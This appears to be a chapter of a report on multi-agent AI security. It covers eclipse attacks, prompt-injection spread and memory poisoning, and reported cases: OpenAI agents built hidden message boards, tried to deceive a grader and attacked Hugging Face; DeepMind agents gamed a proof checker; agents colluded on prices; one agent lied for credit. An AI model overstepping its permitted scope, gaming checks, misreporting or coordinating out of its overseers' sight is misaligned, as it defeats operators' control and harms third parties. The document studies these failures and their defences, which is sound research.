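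Agent 1 misreported values in all eight runs, at an average rate of 56%. Most often it described a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. If agent 2 believed both reports, it would take the square that was really worth 1 and leave the better one for agent 1. The team would score 3 points either way, so the lies would change only how the agents shared the credit, and an operator could not detect them from the team's score.

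Agent 1 had explicit instructions to value its own score, and agent 2 could not verify the reports. The experiment therefore shows that an agent may lie for credit under those conditions, but not that training would make agents lie more generally.

### Payment and graduated sanctions

The ten firms could use a fee on each repair to pay agents for checks they would otherwise do for free. A price can also discourage overuse. If each request to Anthropic's job queue had cost a tenth of a cent, 2.4 million requests would have cost $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job. An agent with a limited budget would have had a good reason to send fewer requests.

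Paying agents for work can lead them to fake it. An agent that earns $3 per check can approve a hundred repairs without reading them, just as bulletin-board users uploaded random text to get credit for contributing. Somebody still has to monitor the checkers and penalise those that cheat.

Political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, a study of how people govern shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, identifies graduated sanctions as a common feature of arrangements that last. These are penalties that start small and increase for repeated or serious breaches. On the test server, an agent that exceeded its hours might first get a warning, then lose access for a day, and later for a month.

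A small first penalty suits AI agents because they make many honest mistakes. It alerts the operator to a fault in the agent's instructions without doing the firm much harm.

A mild first penalty is easy to exploit. If a first breach gains an agent $5 and the penalty is $1, an operator with ten agents can net $40 by having each break the rule once, and an operator that can return under new names can repeat this indefinitely. The group therefore needs to count breaches by operator. The penalty also has to reach somebody who can act on it, because an agent that restarts without its memory will have no record of the warning.

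### Who pays for enforcement

Enforcement also uses resources. Suppose an agent in the public goods game can spend 1 unit to take 3 units from a free-rider. Free-riding gains 6 units, so an agent must spend 2 units to cancel the gain. If the free-rider then starts to contribute, everybody benefits, including agents that spent nothing on the punishment, so each agent has an incentive to let another spend the 2 units. The group could punish agents that fail to punish, but some agent would have to spend units on that as well.

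*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes paying volunteers to monitor other agents. Its example is a website where agents post content, but the scheme could also work for repairs. An agent would pay one token to submit a repair, and the system would choose a volunteer at random to check it. The volunteer would earn a reward only by proving that the repair is faulty. If one repair in twenty were faulty by accident, the reward would be 20 tokens, so a check would earn one token on average.

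As in the token system that Kash and colleagues analysed, agents volunteer when they run low on tokens. The tokens also stay within the group. A randomly chosen agent receives each submission fee, and another agent with enough tokens pays each reward. If tokens could enter or leave the group, a run of good or bad luck among the checkers could leave it with too many or too few. The scheme doesn't rely on fines, which an agent could escape by leaving and returning under a new name.

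Alechina and colleagues prove that the scheme can have every submission checked if faults are always accidental, the group is large enough, and its members care enough about the future. They also prove that perfect enforcement is impossible when agents can gain by deliberately submitting bad work. If checkers caught every attempt, nobody would try, and the checkers would have nothing to find. Since checking takes effort, they would stop doing it and merely claim to have checked, so agents could again gain by submitting bad work.

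The group can still keep cheating rare by checking only some submissions, chosen after the agents have submitted. In the earlier example, a sham repair earns $30 and an honest one $20. If the group checks a random third of repairs before paying for them, a sham earns $30 only two-thirds of the time, or $20 on average, which is no better than an honest repair. To give checkers a reason to keep looking when shams are rare, the designer chooses a tolerable rate of bad work, such as 1%, and sets the reward for finding a bad submission at 100 tokens. A check then still earns one token on average.

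The scheme assumes that a checker can prove a fault with almost no burden on anyone else. This is plausible when a repair crashes the program, but less so when it makes the code harder to maintain. In simulations, the scheme worked well with 1,000 agents and tolerably with 100, so ten firms are probably too few. A public board with thousands of agents would suit it better, although an operator could more easily submit bad work there under one name and try to collect the reward under another.

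## Isolation from honest peers

Votes, ratings and penalties for free-riding protect the task board only if agents learn about them. In an eclipse attack, the attacker controls all of an agent's contacts, such as all three of agent 4's neighbours, so everything the agent learns about the group passes through the attacker.

The same contacts also carry whatever the participant sends. Suppose a repair needs six votes and exactly six agents favour it, including agent 4. The attacker can drop agent 4's vote and tell agent 4 that the repair passed, when it actually failed with five votes. Agent 4 then installs a repair that the group rejected.

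Giving each operator one vote does not prevent isolation. An operator may still run several agents, and three of them can surround agent 4 without casting a vote. Isolation also reduces the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate. Ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, but an eclipsed agent is as unreliable to the others as a faulty one. An attacker with one vote that eclipses three honest agents therefore leaves the group with four unreliable members, one more than it can tolerate.

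In a network split, by contrast, failed links divide the group into parts that cannot reach each other. If the ten agents split into two groups of five, neither group can collect six votes, but nobody controls which messages the agents on either side receive. A denial-of-service attack sends an agent so many requests that it cannot work. Its operator will usually notice this, whereas an eclipsed agent keeps getting prompt, plausible replies. Agents can also isolate themselves, as Anthropic's programming agents did when they avoided one another's files, but those agents could have opened the files at any time.

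### How an attacker fills the contact list

A newcomer to a peer-to-peer network needs the address of at least one participant. It asks that participant for more addresses, saves them as a list of candidates, and connects to some of them. When one of these contacts leaves, the newcomer picks a replacement from its list or asks its other contacts for suggestions. After a restart, it may have to choose all its contacts again.

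An attacker can invent many names and get them onto the participant's list of candidate contacts. If a share s of the candidates is hostile and the participant picks k contacts at random from a long list, the chance that all k are hostile is s^k. The table shows this chance for different values of k.

| Hostile candidates | 3 contacts | 8 contacts | 16 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.0003% | Under 0.0001% |
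| 50% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 44% |

Eight contacts give excellent protection when 20% of candidates are hostile and poor protection when 80% are. In a network with 1,000 honest participants, an attacker needs 250 false names to reach 20% and 4,000 to reach 80%. The protection therefore depends on how much money or effort it takes to create each name.

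The table's figures apply only if each choice is random and independent of the others. The choices are no longer independent once a participant relies on its contacts for suggestions, because hostile contacts can suggest only other hostile participants. Suppose they always do so, while honest contacts suggest an honest candidate 80% of the time. A participant starts with eight contacts, of which 6.4 are honest on average, and repeatedly replaces a random contact with one suggested by another random contact. Each replacement reduces the expected number of honest contacts by 2.5%, leaving about 3.2 on average after 27 replacements and about 0.5 after 100. A participant that loses all its honest contacts cannot regain one through suggestions.

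### Attacks on working networks

*Eclipse Attacks on Overlay Networks* (Singh, Ngan and colleagues, 2006) found that a modest number of colluding participants could cut many others off from honest peers by giving biased suggestions of whom to connect to. To surround so many victims, the colluders need more links than an ordinary participant has. The paper therefore proposes that participants anonymously check how many links their contacts have and refuse those above a limit. An attacker with unlimited false identities could spread its links among them, so the check works only if identities are also limited.

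In 2015, Heilman and colleagues showed that an attacker with enough internet addresses could control every connection of a computer on the Bitcoin network. Each computer keeps a list of addresses it has heard of and chooses its contacts from that list. The attacker fills the list with its own addresses, then waits for the victim to restart and choose again. A seller whose computer is isolated in this way might see a payment that the rest of the network never records, and hand over goods without being paid. Bitcoin's developers later adopted several of the paper's countermeasures, including testing whether an old address still works before letting a new one replace it.

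*Total Eclipse of the Heart* (Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer, 2020) describes an attack on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer network for storing and sharing files. An IPFS computer kept a routing table for finding other peers and a larger set of open connections. Once a minute, if it had more than 900 connections, it closed those with the lowest scores until 600 remained. The score was supposed to measure how useful a peer was, and honest peers usually had between 0 and about 20 points.

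The researchers ran many invented participants from a single machine and linked enough of them to the victim to trigger the clean-up. A contact could earn 10 to 16 points by repeatedly offering an empty block of data, and another point for each computer whose traffic it relayed, even if that computer was invented. The victim then closed its honest links because they had lower scores. When it asked its remaining contacts for other participants, they left out the honest ones.

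The routing table sorted contacts by a mathematical distance between their names, so the attackers also needed names at the right distances. They generated about 146 billion in advance, at 8,000 to 10,000 per second on each processor core. A hundred cores could do this in about two days, and the attackers could reuse the same names against any victim.

Prünster and colleagues tested the attack 100 times on their own newly started computers, connected to the live network. Hostile contacts filled every victim's routing table in less than ten minutes. The chance of a complete eclipse passed 50% in under 17 minutes and reached about 75% within an hour. The attacker then needed only four links to keep a victim eclipsed, because the software looked for new entry points only when it had fewer than four. When the victim used the settings of the network's official entry computers, the attack filled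 its routing table but did not completely eclipse it. Filling an official entry computer's table would still be serious, because newcomers get their first contacts from it.

Version 0.5 of the IPFS software, released in May 2020, rewrote one of the vulnerable components. Version 0.6.1 increased the resources needed for the attack by several orders of magnitude, and version 0.7 stopped working with older, vulnerable releases. The published success rates therefore apply to software that has since been replaced. They still show that having many contacts offers little protection when an attacker can influence how a participant ranks them.

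### What reaches an AI agent

Apart from what its model learned in training, an AI agent knows only what is in its context, the text the model reads before choosing the next step. Peers can add to that text through messages, files, search results and notes the agent saved earlier. To eclipse an agent, or isolate it from honest peers, an attacker has to control everything in the context that concerns the group, whether or not the attacker controls any network links.

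Agents may find their peers through a registry or a search engine. In open environments, as Reid and colleagues point out, these are part of public infrastructure that the agent's operator doesn't control. An agent that picks the eight highest-ranked entries is much easier to surround than one that picks eight at random, because the attacker needs only eight names if they rank at the top. Ratings may be a cheap way to get them there. Xiong and colleagues found a median price of $0.0027 per review on the Base blockchain. At that price, five perfect reviews for each of the eight names would cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of registering the names.

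Reading the entries carefully may not help, because whoever registers an agent or tool also writes its description. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, gave malicious skills (installable packages of instructions and programs) to agents built on twelve models. When the testers moved the malicious part from the description into the accompanying programs, safety scores dropped sharply for all twelve models.

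A worker under an orchestrator usually learns about the group only from that orchestrator, so an attacker that takes over the orchestrator isolates every worker from honest peers at once. Links between workers would let them compare what the orchestrator told each of them.

The argument that an attacker could eclipse an AI agent in an open network rests mainly on analogy with Bitcoin and IPFS. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) described the security of interacting agents as understudied and scattered across several fields. The mechanism should carry over wherever software picks an agent's contacts by fixed rules, but it is less clear what happens when a language model picks them. If eight unrelated suppliers all recommend one another, the model might treat this as a warning sign or as evidence that they can be trusted.

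Huang and colleagues' experiment on false answers comes closest to measuring how isolation affects an agent's beliefs. An agent alone with one attacker adopted the false answer about as often as agents that also had eight honest peers. But those peers had no evidence beyond what the agent already had, whereas the honest scouts in Anthropic's test could contradict the lying scout. Cutting an agent off from honest peers should therefore do the most damage when they know something the agent cannot work out for itself, such as how the others voted.

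### More links carry more attacks

Adding contacts makes an eclipse, in which all of an agent's contacts are hostile, less likely, but it also makes the agent more likely to have at least one hostile contact. If 20% of candidates are hostile, an agent with three randomly chosen contacts has a 0.8% chance of being eclipsed and a 49% chance of having at least one hostile contact. With eight contacts, the chance of an eclipse is close to zero, but the chance of at least one hostile contact is 83%. With sixteen, the chance of at least one is 97%.

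More links also help a malicious instruction spread. Suppose each agent that receives the instruction has a 10% chance of obeying it and sending it to all its contacts. If each agent has eight contacts, each agent that obeys causes 0.8 others to obey on average, and the outbreak dies out. With sixteen contacts, that average is up to 1.6, and the outbreak grows until it runs out of new agents to reach.

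Microsoft saw such a chain in tests on a network of agents. A single malicious message passed from agent to agent, extracted private data at each step and drew in agents uninvolved in the original exchange. Microsoft Research adds that it may be impossible to trace such an attack to its source from any single agent's view. A small fraction of the agents adopted habits that limited how far attacks spread.

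Turning off direct messages may not stop an attack from spreading between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that travel through shared files and the memories of assistants that never message each other. Each of its larger simulations has 30 people, whose assistants carry out about 190 tasks. By design, 65 to 80% of assistants are within three hand-offs of one that the attack reaches first, and each assistant can receive the attack through two to six independent files. An operator that counted only messages would find no links between these assistants.

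Links between agents can also carry warnings. *Agents of Chaos* (Bau Lab, 2026), a study of agents under attack, describes an agent called Doug that noticed a repeated manipulation attempt and warned another agent, Mira. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy, though nobody had told them to coordinate. If an attacker had controlled the link between them and blocked the warning, Mira would have had to notice the manipulation alone.

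A group can try to block harmful sources while keeping its other links. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulations in which agents with varied human profiles spread misinformation. Labelling claims with accuracy scores and blocking particular influential agents reduced the spread, especially in networks where a few agents had most of the links. Encouraging comments had no significant effect. The simulations imitate people on a social platform, so they support the general approach more than any particular setting for working agents.

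An attacker can also use blocking to isolate an honest agent. If agents can vote to exclude a peer based on accusations they haven't checked, the attacker only needs to make a convincing one. The other agents then cut off the honest one themselves, much as the IPFS computers closed their own connections to honest peers.

### Eight simulated worlds

A study by Emergence AI, a New York startup, shows how attacks and corrections spread through groups whose members could all reach one another. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes it in detail. The researchers created eight identical simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a different model, and the eighth mixed models. The agents had more than 120 tools, could send messages and post on a town notice board, and received real daily news.

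Most towns ran for 16 days, according to Inc. Russia. The town that used Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day because all its agents had run out of energy. Only seven towns therefore faced the planned attacks, which may be why Barkley (2026) counts seven worlds in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*.

The first attack began on day four and came in three waves. An anonymous message linked to a page that promised free credits and supplied code to run. A similar message followed in a resident's name, and a third contained the malicious instructions itself. Agents in all seven towns recognised the attack and warned others, but some still opened the link, ran the code or saved it.

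All ten agents in the town that used Gemini 3.5 Flash encountered the attack. One correctly identified it within minutes but later copied the attacker's methods to cheat other residents out of money. Agents could therefore encounter the attack through a neighbour without seeing the original message.

About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the same town found the malicious address in an old message and tried to open it again. The researchers had already taken the page offline, so the visit did no harm. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested the problem was over. Three agents in the Mistral town had also filed the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

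Disconnecting an agent from an attacker therefore does not remove what the attacker has already told it. *AgentCanary* found that stored malicious content severely threatened most of the agents it tested, because many appeared to trust anything they retrieved from memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of attacks that outlast the session in which they began, distinguishes agents that retain a malicious rule from those that go on to follow it. The Mistral agents had at least retained the code, while the Gemini agent acted on the old address. An operator who checks only for bad actions would not notice a retained rule until an agent followed it.

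On day ten, the researchers sent every agent a forged memo from the town hall, which said that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI development, including the towns themselves. All the towns reacted before anyone checked the claim. Agents in the DeepSeek town found within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and published a correction. Over the next five days, agents in that town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

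These agents had honest neighbours and a news source that the memo's author did not control, so they had not been eclipsed. Most still acted without consulting the news source. So although honest contacts and outside information are necessary for correcting a false belief, they may not be enough.

The study is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do. Each model had only one town to itself, so differences between towns might be due to chance. Techno-Science notes that the researchers designed the environment to expose weaknesses. Emergence AI concludes that the surrounding software, rather than an agent's judgement, should prevent dangerous actions. Qubit points out that the company sells services based on this idea, though it has also published its data for others to check.

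### Defences and what they cost

An agent is harder to isolate if it finds contacts in several unrelated ways. Suppose 95% of the entries in a registry are hostile. An agent that draws all eight of its contacts from the registry has a 66% chance of an eclipse, in which every contact is hostile. If it draws six from the registry and keeps two long-standing business partners, each with an independent 5% chance of being controlled by the attacker, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But reserving places for old partners makes it harder for honest newcomers to get work, and somebody has to maintain each relationship.

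Old contacts help only if the agent still has them after a restart. IPFS computers lost theirs and returned to the same eight entry points, which made those attractive targets. An AI agent that starts each session with an empty context has the same weakness unless its harness saves the contacts. The agent should not be able to change the saved list without its operator's approval, because a malicious message could persuade it to delete an honest partner. Getting that approval takes time.

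If agent 4 already has agent 2's genuine key, signatures prevent a hostile neighbour between them from changing agent 2's messages, but not from withholding them. If agent 2 numbers its signed messages, agent 4 can see that number 42 is missing when it receives 41 and 43, but there is no gap to see if the neighbour withholds everything after 41. Agent 2 could therefore also send a signed message every hour, so that agent 4 can treat silence as a warning, though the cause may only be a crash or a slow connection.

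Agents can also confirm important claims through an independent channel. Two agents in the Bau Lab study correctly rejected someone who impersonated their owner and claimed that his credentials had been compromised, but Bau Lab calls their verification circular. A check is circular if it relies on the thing in doubt, as when an agent asks a possibly stolen account to confirm that it hasn't been stolen. A telephone call to a number the operator already had would be independent, but it takes up a person's time, so it suits large payments but not every entry on the task board.

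For routine entries, agent 4's harness could compare its copy of the board each day with that of a randomly chosen participant outside its usual contacts. Even if 80% of these participants are hostile and lie about their copies, the chance of choosing only hostile ones in ten checks is about 11%. The harness needs a membership list from a source that the attacker doesn't control. It will also raise false alarms, because honest copies can differ while new entries spread through the group.

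None of these checks stops an honest contact from passing on something harmful. Emergence AI recommends that agents be unable to run code from outside, send money to unknown addresses or save strangers' instructions in their notes. Such limits would let a group keep many links with less risk of contagion. The maintenance agents cannot adopt these limits in full, because they have to test one another's repairs by running them. They could run each repair in a disposable virtual machine with no access to passwords, money or long-term memory. This would take extra computing time and would miss faults that appear only when the program is connected to real accounts.

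## Coordination that operators did not authorise

Suppose the ten maintenance agents start leaving each other notes in the comments of the accounting program's code, where none of the firms thinks to look, and agree to approve every repair without testing it. This saves each agent work, but the ten firms are now paying for tests that no agent runs. This happens even though the agents coordinate very well. Every name on the board is genuine, all the messages arrive, and no agent does less than the others.

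This is unauthorised coordination, in which agents work together in ways or through channels that their operators did not approve. Operators may object to the channel, to what the agents use it for, or both. If the ten agents had made their agreement openly on the task board, the firms could have objected only to the agreement. In ordinary teamwork, operators would object to neither. For example, the 45 agents that looked for security flaws for Anthropic did the job it had set, through a forum it had given them.

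Agents can also act alike without exchanging messages. If all ten run the same model and each decides by itself that testing isn't worth the tokens, the repairs still go unchecked. The firms would then have no notes to find or channel to close, so they would have to change the agents' instructions or models.

It would be more dangerous if the agents had lasting aims, hid them in every task and planned to act on them together when they got the chance. Anderson distinguishes such agents from those that misbehave only in a particular situation, such as when they are stuck on a test. The firms could not tell from the notes in the code which kind of agent they had. They could learn more by checking whether the agents also deceived them on tasks where deception saved no work.

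### The message board of July 2026

The fullest accounts of a real case are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and return a hidden piece of data as proof. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. But the agents installed software from a shared internal repository, and about 1,200 of them used it to leave one another messages. Between July 8 and July 13, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

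Agents had created such a board before. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach during training on May 12 and left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and then added their own. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert found that agents were using the repository as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the repository down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7.

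A new board appeared the next day. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible to solve in the intended way. It noticed that other agents could read the names of folders it created, so it used a folder name to ask them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the agents on the board were stuck too. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

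The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check their records to see whether they had exploited the specified flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. Their joint work gained them nothing, because OpenAI was not running that check and they could have passed by submitting the flag.

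The agents organised this work quickly. A second agent, which had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began to hand out jobs. METR estimates that this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages. These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

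The group came to depend on a few coordinators, although nobody had set up a central authority. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time for reasons METR could not establish, and activity fell sharply.

METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, and some even volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, because their records showed they had seen the flag too early, so volunteering was less of a sacrifice than it appears. Other agents were reluctant, and the agents recruiting them sometimes pressured them considerably.

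### Peers as a reason to continue

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. Anderson cites the reasoning of one agent that continued because its peers did. OpenAI describes another that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it.

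METR used a model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grader or information about it, 25 had an assignment or a role in the division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, agents got a plan and an opportunity from their peers more often than they got a motive.

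The 90% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents on it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

A few agents refused to take part. One recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, asked the group to approve or veto the idea, and received a clear veto. Anderson, writing while investigations were still under way, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the group. OpenAI has since reported that some agents took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data.

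OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, and the models refused fewer such requests. OpenAI's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, did not cover these tests. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

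In a later test, the instructions and harness from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, but much better evidence of what such agents can organise when their developer removes most safeguards and does not monitor them.

Some details may also be wrong. METR had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. The accounts of agents' motives are more likely to be wrong than the approximate numbers of agents and messages.

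Agents from more than one developer have formed unauthorised channels in other cases. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents, which were supposed to have read-only internet access, asked one another for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Anderson also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

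### A cheat that spread through an approved library

OpenAI's agents had to make their own channel. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, describes agents that misused channels researchers had given them.

Clark and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe an experiment in which researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the grader would detect it.

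In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture. It could make the conjecture trivially true without changing its text, much as someone could "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5 by declaring that "5" means four.

The library published these false proofs as successes. Agents reading it for useful techniques found the cheat and copied it, and others learned of it through messages. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded.

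| Group | Agents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the cheat despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and acted against it |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working without noticing it |

The converts had seen that cheats went unpunished, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. They also had a reason to hurry, because each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted answer. An honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and then lose the problem to a cheat that had made almost no effort. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) illustrates this pressure with a fishing fleet. Ninety boats turn back after a warning about whales, while ten sail on and return with a catch, which gives the ninety a reason to ignore the next warning.

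The whistleblowers used the same channels that had spread the cheat. Prover-beta examined the library, warned three other agents privately, filed formal complaints and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Others suggested repairs to the grader or asked the organisers to cancel the credit gained by cheating and reopen the problems.

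They could not stop the cheating because none of these actions had any force. Complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. The agents could not formally dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14, but this would have helped only under some voting rules. If a simple majority of votes cast could remove a proof, and only the agents that knew about the cheat voted, the whistleblowers would have won. If removal required a majority of all 100 agents, they would have had to inform and persuade 27 of the 62 unaware agents before the problems ran out.

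The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The numbers in each group could still vary considerably between runs.

### Prices that agents set together

Anthropic tested whether agents would coordinate when people expected them to compete. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers favour the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit.

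Suppose three sellers pay $10 per item, charge $14 and share 90 customers equally. Each earns $120. A seller that cuts its price by a cent wins all 90 customers and earns about $359, as long as the others do not react. If each seller keeps undercutting the rest, the price falls towards $10. But if the others immediately match a cut to $13, each seller earns only $90, so a seller that expects this has a reason to stay at $14.

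When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would hurt everyone's margin. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the cent through a public list of offers, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Sellers can use public prices to signal to rivals that they will follow price cuts or hold their own price. However, identical sellers that compete fiercely will also charge identical prices, just above the wholesale price. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far prices stayed above that level, which Anthropic does not report for this version. The evidence of collusion is therefore much stronger with the private channel than without it.

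The game also shows that unauthorised coordination can harm people other than the operators. High prices served the profit goal that each agent had received, at buyers' expense. An operator that wants its agent to avoid such agreements has to prohibit them, because an instruction to maximise profit gives the agent a reason to join.

### Why agents coordinate without permission

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of legitimate training. The company lets a model delegate work on some tasks to other agents, which can communicate with one another. Anderson describes this as subagent training, in which agents learn to work under an orchestrator. An agent that has learned to carry out assignments may follow any message that looks like an assignment, whoever sends it. This would explain why an agent accepted a peer's "GO" as permission.

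The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without tools for teamwork communicated through side channels during training. This behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

Training may instead have rewarded the unauthorised behaviour directly. According to the technical report, the first message board and unintended internet access were available while the research model trained. If agents that used the board completed more tasks, training would have made them more likely to use such boards again, even without subagent training. OpenAI could separate the two causes by training otherwise identical models with and without multi-agent tasks, and giving neither access to the board. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

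Anderson would find subagent training the less worrying cause, because a developer could change how it trains agents to work together. The problem would be harder to fix if agents had learned from many kinds of task that recruiting others is useful.

Reward-seeking confined to one situation explains the group's purpose better than a lasting hidden plan does. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample were trying to get past the grader. Some also tampered with their own records, and in the cases METR examined, their stated aim was to deceive the grader, not people. However, an agent that concealed a lasting plan well would not have written it down.

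After OpenAI erased the board, an agent started a new one. The agent seems to have arrived at the idea while working on its own problem, so the board's return need not reflect a lasting plan. The model still tended to communicate in this way, and no agent needed to remember the earlier board.

Reward-seeking does not fully explain why agents helped others at their own expense. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help once it could no longer improve that score, even if it believed it had little to lose. A learned habit of working for a group would explain the helping, which is another point in favour of OpenAI's explanation.

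Agents also learn from what their peers do. The DeepMind agents that took up cheating may have been imitating peers who cheated, or they may have inferred from those peers' success that nobody was enforcing the rule. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting agents watch a peer cheat and lose its credit. Agents that infer whether the rule is enforced should then stay honest, while some of those that only imitate would still cheat.

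A shared model probably made coordination easier. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. But agents that share a model can still behave differently. All 100 of DeepMind's agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they still divided into cheats and whistleblowers. What each agent had seen, and how its own work was going, probably explains much of this difference.

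Copies of one model can all start to misbehave at once, so their misconduct can be dangerous even without a lasting aim. As Anderson points out, a developer has not ruled out a large, sudden failure by showing only that its models have no lasting hidden aims.

It is unclear how easily misconduct spreads in general. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied misaligned ideas that pass between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate at present. He suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would catch on. The OpenAI and DeepMind cases give this suggestion some support. In both, a promising way to get past a grader spread among agents that had good reason to adopt it because they were stuck or hurried. Agents may have much less reason to adopt an idea that researchers invent and plant. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026)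 on influence through subliminal associations, which he expects to be much harder to filter or monitor.

### Closing channels or providing open ones

As part of its response, OpenAI is closing channels by separating its test environments more strictly from the internet and from its other networks. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

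There is good evidence that closing a channel can limit the harm. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that similar agents probably could not have achieved alone, even with much more time. Activity on the German wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because OpenAI intervened.

Closing every channel is much harder. Agents often need shared services to do their work, and they may be able to pass messages through any service where one agent can leave a trace that another can read. OpenAI erased the first board, but agents had a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. METR also found that the agents had started a smaller board several hours before the main one and had exchanged some files through outside services. Closing private channels may also do little to prevent coordination in a market, where sellers have to publish their prices.

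DeepMind researchers quoted by The Indian Express argue that denying agents legitimate channels encourages them to create unmonitored ones. They recommend that developers instead provide channels that are structured, monitored and attractive to agents. The Next Web similarly says that cutting off communication in the mathematics experiment would have removed the agents' means of auditing one another without preventing the cheating.

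Prover-theta found the flaw by itself and could have cheated without any channel, but other agents learned the method from the library. Without the library and messages, fewer agents would probably have cheated, and fewer could have exposed those that did.

The experiment also doesn't show that agents with an approved channel will refrain from creating hidden ones. To test that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without an approved channel and compare how often agents looked for an unapproved one. An approved channel would also defeat the purpose of some tasks. For example, a test of what each agent can do alone is invalid if the agents share a forum, even a closely monitored one.

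Monitoring helps only if someone is prepared to act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first board, and in June other staff connected a security alert to the board, but the activity continued. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

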